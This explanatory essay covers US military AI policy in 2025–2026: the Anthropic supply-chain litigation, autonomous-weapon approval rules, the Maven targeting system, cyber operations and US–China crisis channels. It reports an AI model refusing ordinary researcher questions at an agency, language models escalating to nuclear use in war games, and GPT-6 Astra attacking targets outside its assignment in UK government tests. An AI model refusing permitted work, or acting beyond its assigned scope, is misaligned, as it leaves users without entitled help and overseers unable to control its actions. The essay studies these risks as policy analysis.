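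The majority's reading of "manipulate" could cover almost any software company, since all of them arrange how their products work. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) raises the question of whether a cloud company would become a risk by saying it will cut off a customer who doesn't pay. Other conditions in the Act might exclude such cases.

The majority had a better point about training, since some of the refusals a company trains into a model may remain after delivery. Steptoe reports that the majority relied partly on an incident in which Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. This appears to be the 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that Lin also discussed. She gave it little weight because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model rather than Claude Gov, and Anthropic had fixed the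 problem.

Lin noted that the government had not explained why its own testing would not find such problems. Testing would find common refusals, but it could easily miss one that occurs once in 10,000 requests. The majority's concern is therefore reasonable, but it applies to every supplier, including those that accept "any lawful use", because all the leading companies train their models to refuse some requests and a contract clause cannot guarantee that a model will comply.

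### The litigation since September

Anthropic asked on 13 October for a rehearing, including by the full D.C. Circuit. It argued that the panel had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. Former CIA director Leon Panetta supported the request, as did other former security officials, who argued that the company's position strengthens the American lead in AI. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reports their filings and one by Catholic theologians. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

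Courts rarely grant requests for a rehearing by the full court. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks this one has a better chance than most because of the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case. That prediction rests on a small sample of three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panels that had sided with the executive. The court does not appear to have ruled on the request by early December.

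The surviving designation still excludes Anthropic from defense work. The original 180-day period for removing its products would have ended around the start of September, but Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* gives a deadline of 30 September. The DOD does not appear to have announced whether it met that deadline. Contractors have to remove Claude from their work only if a DOD contracting officer tells them to in writing. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* still advises defense contractors to treat the designation as an active requirement and to find out where they use Anthropic's technology, even indirectly.

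### What the other companies accepted

OpenAI reached its new agreement with the DOD on the day of the ban. The extracts OpenAI published allow use for all lawful purposes and state that its system will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or DOD policy requires human control. Days later, after public criticism, the company announced an added clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

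OpenAI therefore claimed limits on much the same subjects as Anthropic. The main difference is that Anthropic wanted its own ban on lethal autonomous warfare, whereas OpenAI's clause relies on government rules. OpenAI said that later changes to those rules would not loosen the contract, but the published clause does not make this plain. Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff, quoted in the California ruling. He was writing about a competitor hours after losing the government's business, so his judgment needs independent support.

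OpenAI also said it would run its models in the cloud and keep control of its own safety filters. This gives it more technical control than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. If a supplier's control creates the risk, as the D.C. Circuit's reasoning suggests, OpenAI's arrangement should worry the DOD at least as much as Anthropic's. The DOD's different treatment of the two companies makes more sense as a response to Anthropic's refusal than as a technical judgment.

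The other two companies with July 2025 contracts, xAI and Google, also remained suppliers. Press reports in February said that xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work, and reports in April described a similar agreement with Google. On 1 May the DOD announced agreements to put AI on its classified networks with companies including Google, OpenAI, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and SpaceX, which had by then merged with xAI. Anthropic was not on the list and, as far as public announcements show, was the only one of the four original suppliers that the DOD had excluded by December 2026.

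A larger group of suppliers reduces the DOD's dependence on any one company, but replacing Claude still takes work because staff have to rebuild and retest the tools that used it. The Washington Post reported in March that Claude was "deeply embedded" in military systems.

### Who should set the limits

The best argument for the government is that the public can hold it accountable for defense decisions. Voters can replace a president, and Congress can pass a law or withhold money, but neither can dismiss Amodei. A company that bans a lawful use makes a decision about national defense that nobody elected it to make. The problem is worse when only a few companies can build the best models, because if all of them imposed the same ban, their contracts would in effect become national policy.

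Officers also need to know that their tools will work. Thayer (2026), of the Trump-aligned America First Policy Institute, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses of an essential product. Foretek (2026) reports in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* that a brief supporting the Pentagon also cites Anthropic's own warnings about frontier AI. Such warnings can support either side, because dangerous technology gives the public a reason to want elected officials in charge and also gives a manufacturer a reason not to sell it for every purpose.

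Anthropic's best argument is that a supplier may decline a use for which its product is unreliable. An aircraft maker can refuse to certify a plane for a certain load without taking control of the air force's decisions. Anthropic knows from training and testing where Claude tends to fail, and Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from this knowledge, not from doubts about the DOD's expertise. He also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, which makes the comparison with a veto less convincing, because the DOD could still do what it wanted with another company's model.

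This argument is much stronger for weapons than for surveillance. Amodei warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, but his main worry was that AI would make mass surveillance too effective. That worry is a judgment about what the law should allow, and an AI company has no special authority on that question. The company may still refuse to take part, as any seller may, but it would then be refusing as a matter of conscience, and the reply that elected officials should make the law is more persuasive.

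Lawmakers' power to change the law matters less if they haven't used it. An "any lawful use" standard is only as strict as the law on a particular use. Federal law and the Constitution restrict some kinds of surveillance of Americans but let the government buy much commercial data. No US statute generally requires a person to approve each attack by an autonomous weapon. Most of the specific rules on these weapons come from the DOD's own directive, which the department can rewrite without asking Congress.

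## 2026: AI in command and control, and who must approve an attack

Superintelligence Strategy advises armed forces to adopt AI in command and control, but to keep explicit human approval for severe or escalatory attacks. The US government's 2025 documents promote the use of AI in command and control but contain no rule on human approval for such attacks.

The Action Plan comes closest to setting a condition in the opening lines of its defense section, where the White House wants the armed forces to adopt AI while ensuring that its use is "secure and reliable". Those are properties of software, and a targeting program that resists hackers and always works as designed can still begin an attack that no officer has approved.

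The plan's list of work to automate covers the department's "major operational" functions, and the AI contracts of July 2025 covered warfighting. Both are broad enough to include command and control, but neither mentions it. The 2025 documents therefore only partly match the paper's advice on command and control, and they omit human approval. Older rules still applied, but the government began to change some of them in 2026.

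### Directive 3000.09

The main rule on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), first issued in 2012. It requires weapons with autonomous functions to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate".

How much scrutiny a weapon gets depends mainly on who selects its targets. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of them, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets by itself once someone activates it. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. A drone sent to attack any tank of one model in a valley is therefore autonomous, even though a person chose the model and the valley.

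| What the weapon does | Example | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks only targets an operator selected | A drone that homes in on a truck its pilot has marked | No |
| Selects objects to hit in defense of a base or crewed vehicle, under supervision | A gun that shoots down incoming rockets | No |
| Selects objects to hit in defense of uncrewed craft, under supervision | The same kind of gun on a robot ship | No |
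| Applies non-lethal, non-physical force to equipment | Some forms of jamming | No |
| Selects targets in any other way | A drone that circles an area and attacks any radar it finds | Yes, twice |

Three senior officials conduct each review. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, before formal development, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second, before the weapon enters service. They check, among other things, that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended or, if it can't, will stop or ask for instructions. For the second review, they also need evidence that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves. A substantial change to its algorithms or intended targets requires a new review.

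The deputy defense secretary can waive these reviews in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver does not cover the separate requirement for human judgment. The directive excludes some systems, including mines, unarmed vehicles and autonomous cyber capabilities.

When Pentagon official Michael Horowitz presented the directive's 2023 revision to reporters, he said it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" and does not cover early science and technology work, according to Breaking Defense. Horowitz is a political scientist, and Hendrycks and colleagues cite his work on military innovation.

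### Judgment and approval

A commander can exercise judgment long before an attack. Suppose she studies a stretch of coast, confirms that it has no civilian radars, and sends an autonomous drone to hunt for military ones there over the next two hours. She has judged the area, the time and the type of target, and may well have complied with the directive. But when the drone finds a radar, no one approves the strike or checks whether the radar belongs to a third country's visiting warship.

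Hendrycks and colleagues would base the test on how severe or escalatory an attack is, while the department sorts weapons by how they select targets. An ordinary missile that an officer aims at a Chinese destroyer is semi-autonomous, so it needs no senior review, even though firing it could start a war. Two reviews are required for an autonomous drone that hunts trucks in an existing war, where each strike may change little.

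The department already controls escalation through rules of engagement, which can reserve certain targets for senior commanders, the defense secretary or the president. An officer cannot decide alone to sink a Chinese destroyer in peacetime. These rules may provide much of what Superintelligence Strategy recommends, but many are secret and commanders can change them during a war. They also work only if someone recognizes an attack as escalatory before it happens, which they might not do if software misclassifies a foreign ship.

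### The revision ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 Trump told Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle.

The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* urged officials to use it to tighten the definitions. The department does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text remains the latest public version.

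Under Trump's memorandum, the updated text must "respect the chain of command", and commanders remain accountable for lawful use. AI systems must be "controllable", which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action as needed. A system meets that definition if an officer can watch a strike and stop the next one, even if he did not approve the first. A requirement for explicit approval would mean he had to approve the first strike before it happened.

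Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift from putting caution first to putting adoption first. That is a fair account of the memorandum's priorities, though Trump also calls for rigorous testing and criticizes rivals for using AI with little regard for human oversight. He also ordered a classified annex, so a rule on who must approve an attack could exist without being public.

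The military's targeting doctrine, its official procedures for deciding what to strike, gave the clearest sign of a change in who must approve an attack. Officials revised it in April 2026 without announcing it. Bloomberg News later obtained the text, and NDTV carried its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a person initiates the action. It anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and adds that the speed of war and rivals' progress may require "completely autonomous systems".

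This forecast is part of a doctrine and does not authorize any weapon. The chapter acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for ethical guidelines but does not supply them. Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, a Russian summary of the same report, also mentions a warning against relying too heavily on AI results without human control. Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

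The official's phrase is close to what "Superintelligence Strategy" recommends, if "critical" means severe or escalatory. But a statement to a reporter is not binding, and the doctrine that officers study leans toward human monitoring.

### Nuclear launch decisions

The firmest American commitment to human approval covers nuclear weapons and predates the 2025 documents. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

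Congress wrote part of this into law a month later. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions.

Trump's memorandum of June 2026 probably removed one layer of this protection. It rescinds Biden's national security memorandum on AI "and associated guidance". That guidance appears to include a framework from October 2024, which barred agencies from removing humans from the same steps of informing and executing a decision. The statute remains in force, but its wording on human action covers only the execution of a decision.

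The informing step matters because a president would have only minutes to respond to a warning of attack. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported it as a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five. A rule about who may order a launch would not have helped if an automated system had passed the warning upward as fact. The rescission does not show that anyone plans to automate such warnings, and the department may keep the human check in practice.

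### The defense authorization acts for 2026 and 2027

The act for fiscal year 2026 does not require human approval of conventional attacks, but it does require the defense secretary to report waivers of Directive 3000.09 to Congress. According to AGORA's summary, the secretary must notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver. The notice must describe the weapon, explain the reasons for the waiver and state how long it will last. Congress may therefore learn of a waiver after the weapon is in use.

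The same act required the department to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026 to study artificial general intelligence. Its leaders are the deputy defense secretary, who can waive weapon reviews, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, one of the officials who conduct them. The committee must forecast the development of advanced AI, assess what rivals are doing, and propose how the department should adopt and oversee such systems. Its report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027.

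This committee is the closest US defense law comes to addressing the paper's subject, superintelligence. It could consider how a rival would react to a military AGI project, or which decisions commanders should never hand over to AI. Congress asked it for analysis and a strategy, so it cannot require the armed forces to adopt its conclusions.

National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes the best-documented proposal on autonomous systems for fiscal year 2027, section 917 of the Senate Armed Services Committee's bill. The section would authorize a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own budget line, career fields and authority over operational testing. Because the command's purpose would be to spread these weapons, it would have a reason to pass them in testing. As of early October, only the Senate bill contained the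 section, and Congress does not appear to have enacted a final bill by early December.

### The January 2026 AI strategy

In his AI strategy of 9 January 2026, Hegseth moved much faster on adoption than on approval. He wanted the department to become an "'AI-first' warfighting force across all components", as quoted in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). He also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

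The strategy names seven lead projects:

- **Swarm Forge** pairs combat units with technology companies to find new ways of fighting with and against AI.
- **Agent Network** develops AI agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes.
- **Ender's Foundry** speeds up simulation.
- **Open Arsenal** aims to turn technical intelligence about an enemy into new weapons within hours.
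- **Project Grant** uses AI to adjust deterrence as a rival reacts.
- **GenAI.mil** gives staff access to commercial models.
- **Enterprise Agents** automates office work.

In June 2026 the Pentagon announced that it would field Agent Network, a network of AI agents for battle management and targeting. Because it applies AI directly to commanders' decisions, it fully matches what Superintelligence Strategy says about command and control, which the 2025 measures matched only in part. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, promised to keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision", NDTV reports. He used the directive's word, "judgment", but did not say at which step a person must approve an attack.

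Hegseth also set up a board that can waive non-statutory requirements that slow AI projects. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, so the board may be able to waive its requirements, although the directive has its own waiver procedure. It is also unclear whether Congress would have to be notified of a waiver from the board.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional watchdog, surveyed officials responsible for ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects and reported the results in October 2026. Most had taken at least first steps toward following the department's Responsible AI tenets, a set of guidelines from 2021. But four of the ten said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The office that teaches the tenets had filled three of its ten positions,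 according to KJZZ.

Ten projects are too few to represent 300, some were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. The answers about monitoring are still troubling, because the 2026 memorandum and doctrine both rely on monitoring as the main form of human control.

### The Maven Smart System

The US military's best-known AI command system is the Maven Smart System, which the company Palantir built. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video. Commanders now use the system to follow a battle and manage the steps leading to a strike.

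Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar tracks, intercepted signals and the positions of friendly units on one map. Image-recognition software marks objects that may be vehicles, launchers or other military equipment. An analyst examines a marked object and decides whether to nominate it as a target. The software can then rank the nominations and suggest which aircraft or gun should attack each one, based on distance and available ammunition. An authorized officer approves the strike, and another unit carries it out.

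A person makes at least two decisions: what the object is and whether to attack it. The directive does not treat Maven as a weapon because Maven does not fire anything. CSIS argues that the whole chain from detecting a target to striking it should count as a weapon system. This argument has merit, because if the software shapes what officers see, when and in what order, the missile at the end of the chain may be the least autonomous part.

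CSET's 2024 study *Building the Tech Coalition* followed the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps as it developed its use of Maven in exercises. With Maven, about 20 people matched the output of a targeting cell that had needed roughly 2,000 in the Iraq war. The corps set a goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If 20 people met that goal, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time, which may be enough to reject a bad image but hardly enough to consider who else might be in a building.

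The time limit is more serious because Maven's algorithms can misidentify targets. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in the corps identified tanks correctly 84 percent of the time, while the algorithms were right about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent in snow. The figures are old, and newer models are probably more accurate.

There are few reliable reports of Maven's use in combat. An official at US Central Command said Maven had helped find targets for American strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024. In March 2026 The Washington Post reported that Maven, which incorporated Anthropic's Claude, had suggested hundreds of targets in Iran, with coordinates and priorities. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign. The head of Central Command said humans made the final decisions on what to shoot.

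Nobody outside the military can check how long those humans spent on each target, or how often they rejected one. One of the campaign's strikes hit an elementary school beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards in the city of Minab, killing an estimated 120 children. The Pentagon announced an investigation. Public reporting does not establish whether Maven had proposed the target.

### War games with language models

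Researchers have tested part of the worry about a "flash war" between automated systems by letting language models play national leaders.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, a model chose from a ladder of actions that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 percent of the games. Full strategic attacks were rare, but no model ever chose to accommodate its opponent or surrender. The models responded to threats more often by escalating than by complying.

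GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply as a known deadline approached. This result bears most directly on speed, because a military that uses AI to save time will often consult it when time is short.

Tests with other models and formats have given less alarming results. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), by Jensen and colleagues, tested seven models on 400 scenarios. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o chose escalation much less often than Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2 72B. The models picked from a few prepared answers and no opponent reacted to their choices, which may explain some of the difference from Payne's games. The differences between models also suggest that a military's choice of supplier could affect the advice it gets in a crisis.

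Earlier experiments had similar results to Payne's. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had each of five models run eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days, ten times in each of three scenarios. All five models escalated at least somewhat, often in sudden jumps. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on much, but the models could be more aggressive, and they barely changed their behavior when the researchers described the players as pacifists.

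None of this measures the chance of a real flash war. Payne's sample is small and has no human players for comparison. Models have learned from writing about nuclear crises, much of which is about escalation, and they may respond as if the exercise were fiction. More important, the Pentagon uses language models to summarize, rank and recommend, and does not claim to let them choose between peace and nuclear war. A bias toward escalation would therefore affect the battlefield by influencing the officer who reads the advice.

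The RAND study *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) is closer to the paper's scenario. Wong and colleagues had experts play out a conflict in Asia in which both sides used autonomous forces, and found that machine speed led to inadvertent escalation. They ran only one game, and people imagined how the machines would act.

### How often people overrule a machine

Requiring a person to approve an attack helps only if that person sometimes refuses. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite contrary evidence, and some of the best recent studies of it come from medicine.

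Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six cases to diagnose with help from a language model. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. For half of them, the model's advice contained planted errors in three cases. These physicians scored 73 percent on average, compared with 85 percent for those who received only correct advice. Training did not protect them from the errors, even though they were free to ignore the advice and were not in combat.

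*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024) tested a decision closer to a military one. Its 558 volunteers briefly saw aerial images with marks for enemies and for allies or civilians. They then had to recall which was which and decide whether to fire a drone's missile. A robot agreed or disagreed with each choice at random. When it disagreed, volunteers changed their minds 58 percent of the time in one experiment and 67 percent in the other. Their accuracy fell from about 70 percent on their first answers to about 50 percent on their final ones.

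Deferring to software could weaken human approval as a safeguard, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 50 are wrong, and officers judging on their own would spot 70 percent of the errors, or 35. If they defer to the software in two-thirds of those 35 cases, they stop about 12 mistaken strikes and approve the other 38, and every strike carried out still has a human approval on record.

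Trained officers may well do better than volunteers who relied on a fleeting memory. Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft and found that people with a little knowledge of AI trusted it most. The excess trust leveled off among those who knew more. This finding supports proper training, although the results from the Pakistani physicians show that a short course may not be enough.

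During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot crews could intervene, but they had seconds to question a system they had learned to trust. The uses that the directive exempts from senior review include defense against incoming missiles.

### The case for faster decisions

Exempting such defenses is still sensible, because waiting for a person's approval can be fatal. A missile that flies just above the waves at 300 meters a second may first appear on a ship's radar 25 kilometers away, 83 seconds before impact. A supersonic missile at 900 meters a second would take 28 seconds. If 20 supersonic missiles arrive together, an operator who must approve each interception has 1.4 seconds per decision. In 1987 two Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS Stark and killed 37 sailors. The ship had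 an automatic anti-missile gun, but the crew had left it in standby mode.

People also make mistakes that machines don't. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. Some of the crew reported that the aircraft was descending toward them, but the ship's computer correctly recorded it as climbing, and an officer who trusted that data might have held fire.

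Hegseth applied a similar argument to equipment approvals in September 2026, when he told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a counter-drone system. A slow safety review can cost lives, as can a slow decision to fire. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, his memo covers equipment approval and leaves the rules for using the equipment unchanged.

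Speed can also deter a surprise attack. An enemy may attack first if it expects to destroy headquarters and airfields before American commanders can respond. If AI lets scattered units find targets and coordinate within minutes, the enemy has less to gain from striking first. But the same speed also helps whichever side strikes first, so it may make both sides more nervous.

Most of these examples are compatible with the advice in Superintelligence Strategy. Shooting down a missile is usually a lower-level engagement, and the paper does not insist on human approval for each of those. The Vincennes case is an argument for showing officers better information, since the paper would reserve a decision like firing on a possible airliner for a person.

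The two aims conflict when an attack is both escalatory and urgent. For example, an AI system might find a mobile missile launcher on a rival's territory and expect it to fire on an American base within five minutes. Hundreds of people may die while commanders wait for a senior officer's approval, but striking without it may start a much larger war over a misidentified truck. Commanders can prepare by deciding in advance who may approve such a strike, keeping that person within reach, and barring the software from striking if nobody answers. This slows the response somewhat, but only in a small share of attacks. A published US rule could require these steps without slowing missile defense.

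## Offensive cyber operations and crisis communication: what the 2025 documents left out

The 2025 documents, including the drone order and the Action Plan, leave out human approval and two other parts of the military advice in Superintelligence Strategy: using AI in cyberattacks, and setting up hotlines and regular exchanges with rivals. Congress and the White House dealt with cyberattacks in a budget law and a later strategy. The United States reached an agreement with China on crisis communication in September 2026.

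### Cyber defense in the Action Plan

The Action Plan predicts that AI will become more useful for both cyber offense and defense as models get better at programming, but its recommendations cover only defense. Under one of them, the Department of Homeland Security would lead a center where operators of power grids, water systems and other critical infrastructure share information about AI-related threats. Individual industries already have such centers. A bank that detects an attack can report it to the finance industry's center, which then warns other banks.

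The White House also wants the AI systems the government relies on to be secure by design. A system used for homeland security, for instance, should raise an alarm when its performance shifts, since someone may have tampered with its data. Federal agencies would add AI to their cyber incident playbooks, and their security chiefs would consult their AI chiefs during an incident. *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan* (2025), a review by the think tank R Street, describes only cyber measures that protect American systems.

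One recommendation in the AI Action Plan could make offensive cyber operations harder. The plan calls for agencies to share known AI vulnerabilities with companies "as appropriate", and once a company fixes a flaw, US government hackers can no longer use it. Officials from several agencies already decide case by case whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it for intelligence and military use, but the plan does not specify how they should treat flaws in AI systems.

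### Money and strategy for offense

Some of the government's policy on offensive cyber operations predates the AI Action Plan. In 2018 Trump signed a classified memorandum that made it easier for the defense secretary to approve cyberattacks without asking the president each time. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2023, passed more than two years before Superintelligence Strategy came out, required the Pentagon to draw up a five-year plan for AI in cyber operations.

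The budget law of 4 July 2025 provides $1 billion for offensive cyber operations, as part of a package for Indo-Pacific Command, whose area includes China. The law also provides $250 million for Cyber Command's work on AI, 50 times the $5 million that Cyber Command had requested for a new AI project in fiscal year 2026. Congress did not link the two sums, so the Defense Department could spend the AI money on defense and the $1 billion on attacks that use no AI.

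In its regular budget request for fiscal year 2026, the Pentagon asked for about $15 billion for all its cyber activities, but the public totals do not show how much of that pays for attacks. If the department spends the $1 billion evenly over four years, the money will add $250 million a year, less than 2 percent of that request.

Trump brought AI and cyber offense closer together in his March 2026 national cyber strategy. The first of its six pillars is changing adversaries' behavior, which Trump promises to do with both offensive and defensive operations. He also wants AI agents to help defend networks and disrupt attackers. The strategy is a few pages long and does not appear to mention attacks on a rival's AI projects.

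The armed forces were already using cyber operations in combat. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Cyber Command had helped clear the way for the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. He did not say whether Cyber Command had used AI.

### What AI models can now do

AI models have become much better at hacking since the Action Plan came out. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government, reported that progress on its cyber tasks had outpaced the earlier trend (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*).

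On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Under the company's 2025 framework, a model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber abilities, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

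AISI tested an early version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2 percent of the simulated runs, the model attacked targets outside its assignment by compromising their suppliers, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent. These rates depend on how AISI set up the simulation and do not predict how often a model would do this in a real operation.

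Even a much lower rate should worry a military. An officer who orders an attack on one enemy network could learn afterward that the software had also broken into a company in a neutral country. Prior approval would not prevent this, because the officer would have approved only the attack on the enemy network.

AI companies have their models' cyber capabilities before the government does, so the department's AI contracts may have done more for cyber offense than any policy document. Anthropic's terms allowed the department to use Claude for offensive cyber operations before their dispute, and Hegseth later demanded that every AI supplier permit "any lawful use." Nobody outside the government can tell how much the armed forces have used these permissions.

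### The same tools for war and for sabotage

Superintelligence Strategy treats cyber offense as both another way for a military to fight and the preferred means of sabotaging a rival's AI project. A state without offensive cyber capabilities would therefore have to threaten missile strikes or give up on deterrence. The paper's table of easy and hard problems lists preparing cyberattacks on AI datacenters as easy, and defining escalation thresholds and signaling intent as hard.

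The United States has paid for offensive cyber tools, but no public document states what would lead it to use them against an AI project. Signaling a threat to use them is hard because they depend on secrecy. A government can display a missile and still fire it later, but a rival that learns of a flaw in its software will fix it, so the threat has to rest on reputation.

Much of the American reputation for offensive cyber operations comes from Stuxnet, a program widely attributed to the United States and Israel. It destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz around 2009, and the plant's engineers at first had trouble telling sabotage from faulty equipment. This supports the claim in Superintelligence Strategy that sabotage can pass for malfunction. But Iran replaced the machines within months and went on enriching uranium, which supports critics who think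 sabotage buys little time.

An intrusion meant to slow a rival's AI project can also be hard to distinguish from preparation for war. In 2024 American agencies said that Chinese state hackers had gained lasting access to energy, water and communications networks in the United States, apparently to disrupt those networks in a crisis. Suppose an engineer finds such an intruder in a power plant that supplies both a large AI datacenter and a naval base. China may be preparing to slow an American AI project or preparing for war over Taiwan, and officials in Washington might have to decide on a response before they know which.

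### How hotlines and exchanges work

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. The two governments set up a direct line the next year. It used teleprinters instead of telephones, which gave leaders time to think and let translators work from an exact text.

The line was useful on 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, when Israeli forces attacked the American ship USS Liberty in the eastern Mediterranean. The US Navy sent aircraft toward the ship, and Soviet forces nearby could have mistaken them for an American intervention. President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Premier Alexei Kosygin that the planes were only going to investigate, and the Soviet Union did not respond with force.

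Regular exchanges have a Cold War precedent too. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 barred American and Soviet ships from simulating attacks on one another and required officers from the two navies to meet every year to review complaints. Dangerous encounters became less common, but the agreement could not stop deliberate acts, and in 1988 two Soviet warships rammed American ones in the Black Sea. Officers could use similar meetings to compare drone flight patterns and agree on what a malfunctioning drone should do.

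### Rivals in the 2025 documents

The Action Plan does not propose a hotline or exchange with rivals. Its section on AI incidents deals with American agencies and companies, and does not cover what to tell another government when an American system causes damage abroad.

The White House discusses the United Nations, the G7, the G20 and several other international bodies under the heading "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies". It supports working with like-minded countries but complains that too many of these bodies' efforts have promoted burdensome rules or "vague 'codes of conduct'", or have been influenced by Chinese companies trying to shape facial recognition standards. It wants American diplomats to use their position in these bodies to promote innovation and American values and to "counter authoritarian influence".

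The United States kept a hotline to Moscow while competing with the Soviet Union nearly everywhere, and it can keep one to Beijing while competing with China over technical standards. The heading therefore does not conflict with the advice in Superintelligence Strategy, but it suggests that the officials who wrote the plan saw China mainly as an opponent to beat and gave little thought to accidents between the two countries.

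Separately, Hegseth said in November 2025 that he and China's defense minister, Dong Jun, had agreed to set up channels between their armed forces to keep incidents from escalating.

### The AI-incident channel of September 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first AI dialogue under Trump's second administration in September 2026. It was part of a round of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led both the trade talks and the dialogue.

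The two governments announced the results at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit later that month. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which are nearly identical. The governments created a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese government promised it "in November 2026".

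The statements also use different names for the technology. The White House calls it "super intelligence", or SI, and said that Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term. The Chinese text uses "AI". Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the name of the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue does not mean it deals with the vastly superhuman systems that Hendrycks and colleagues write about.

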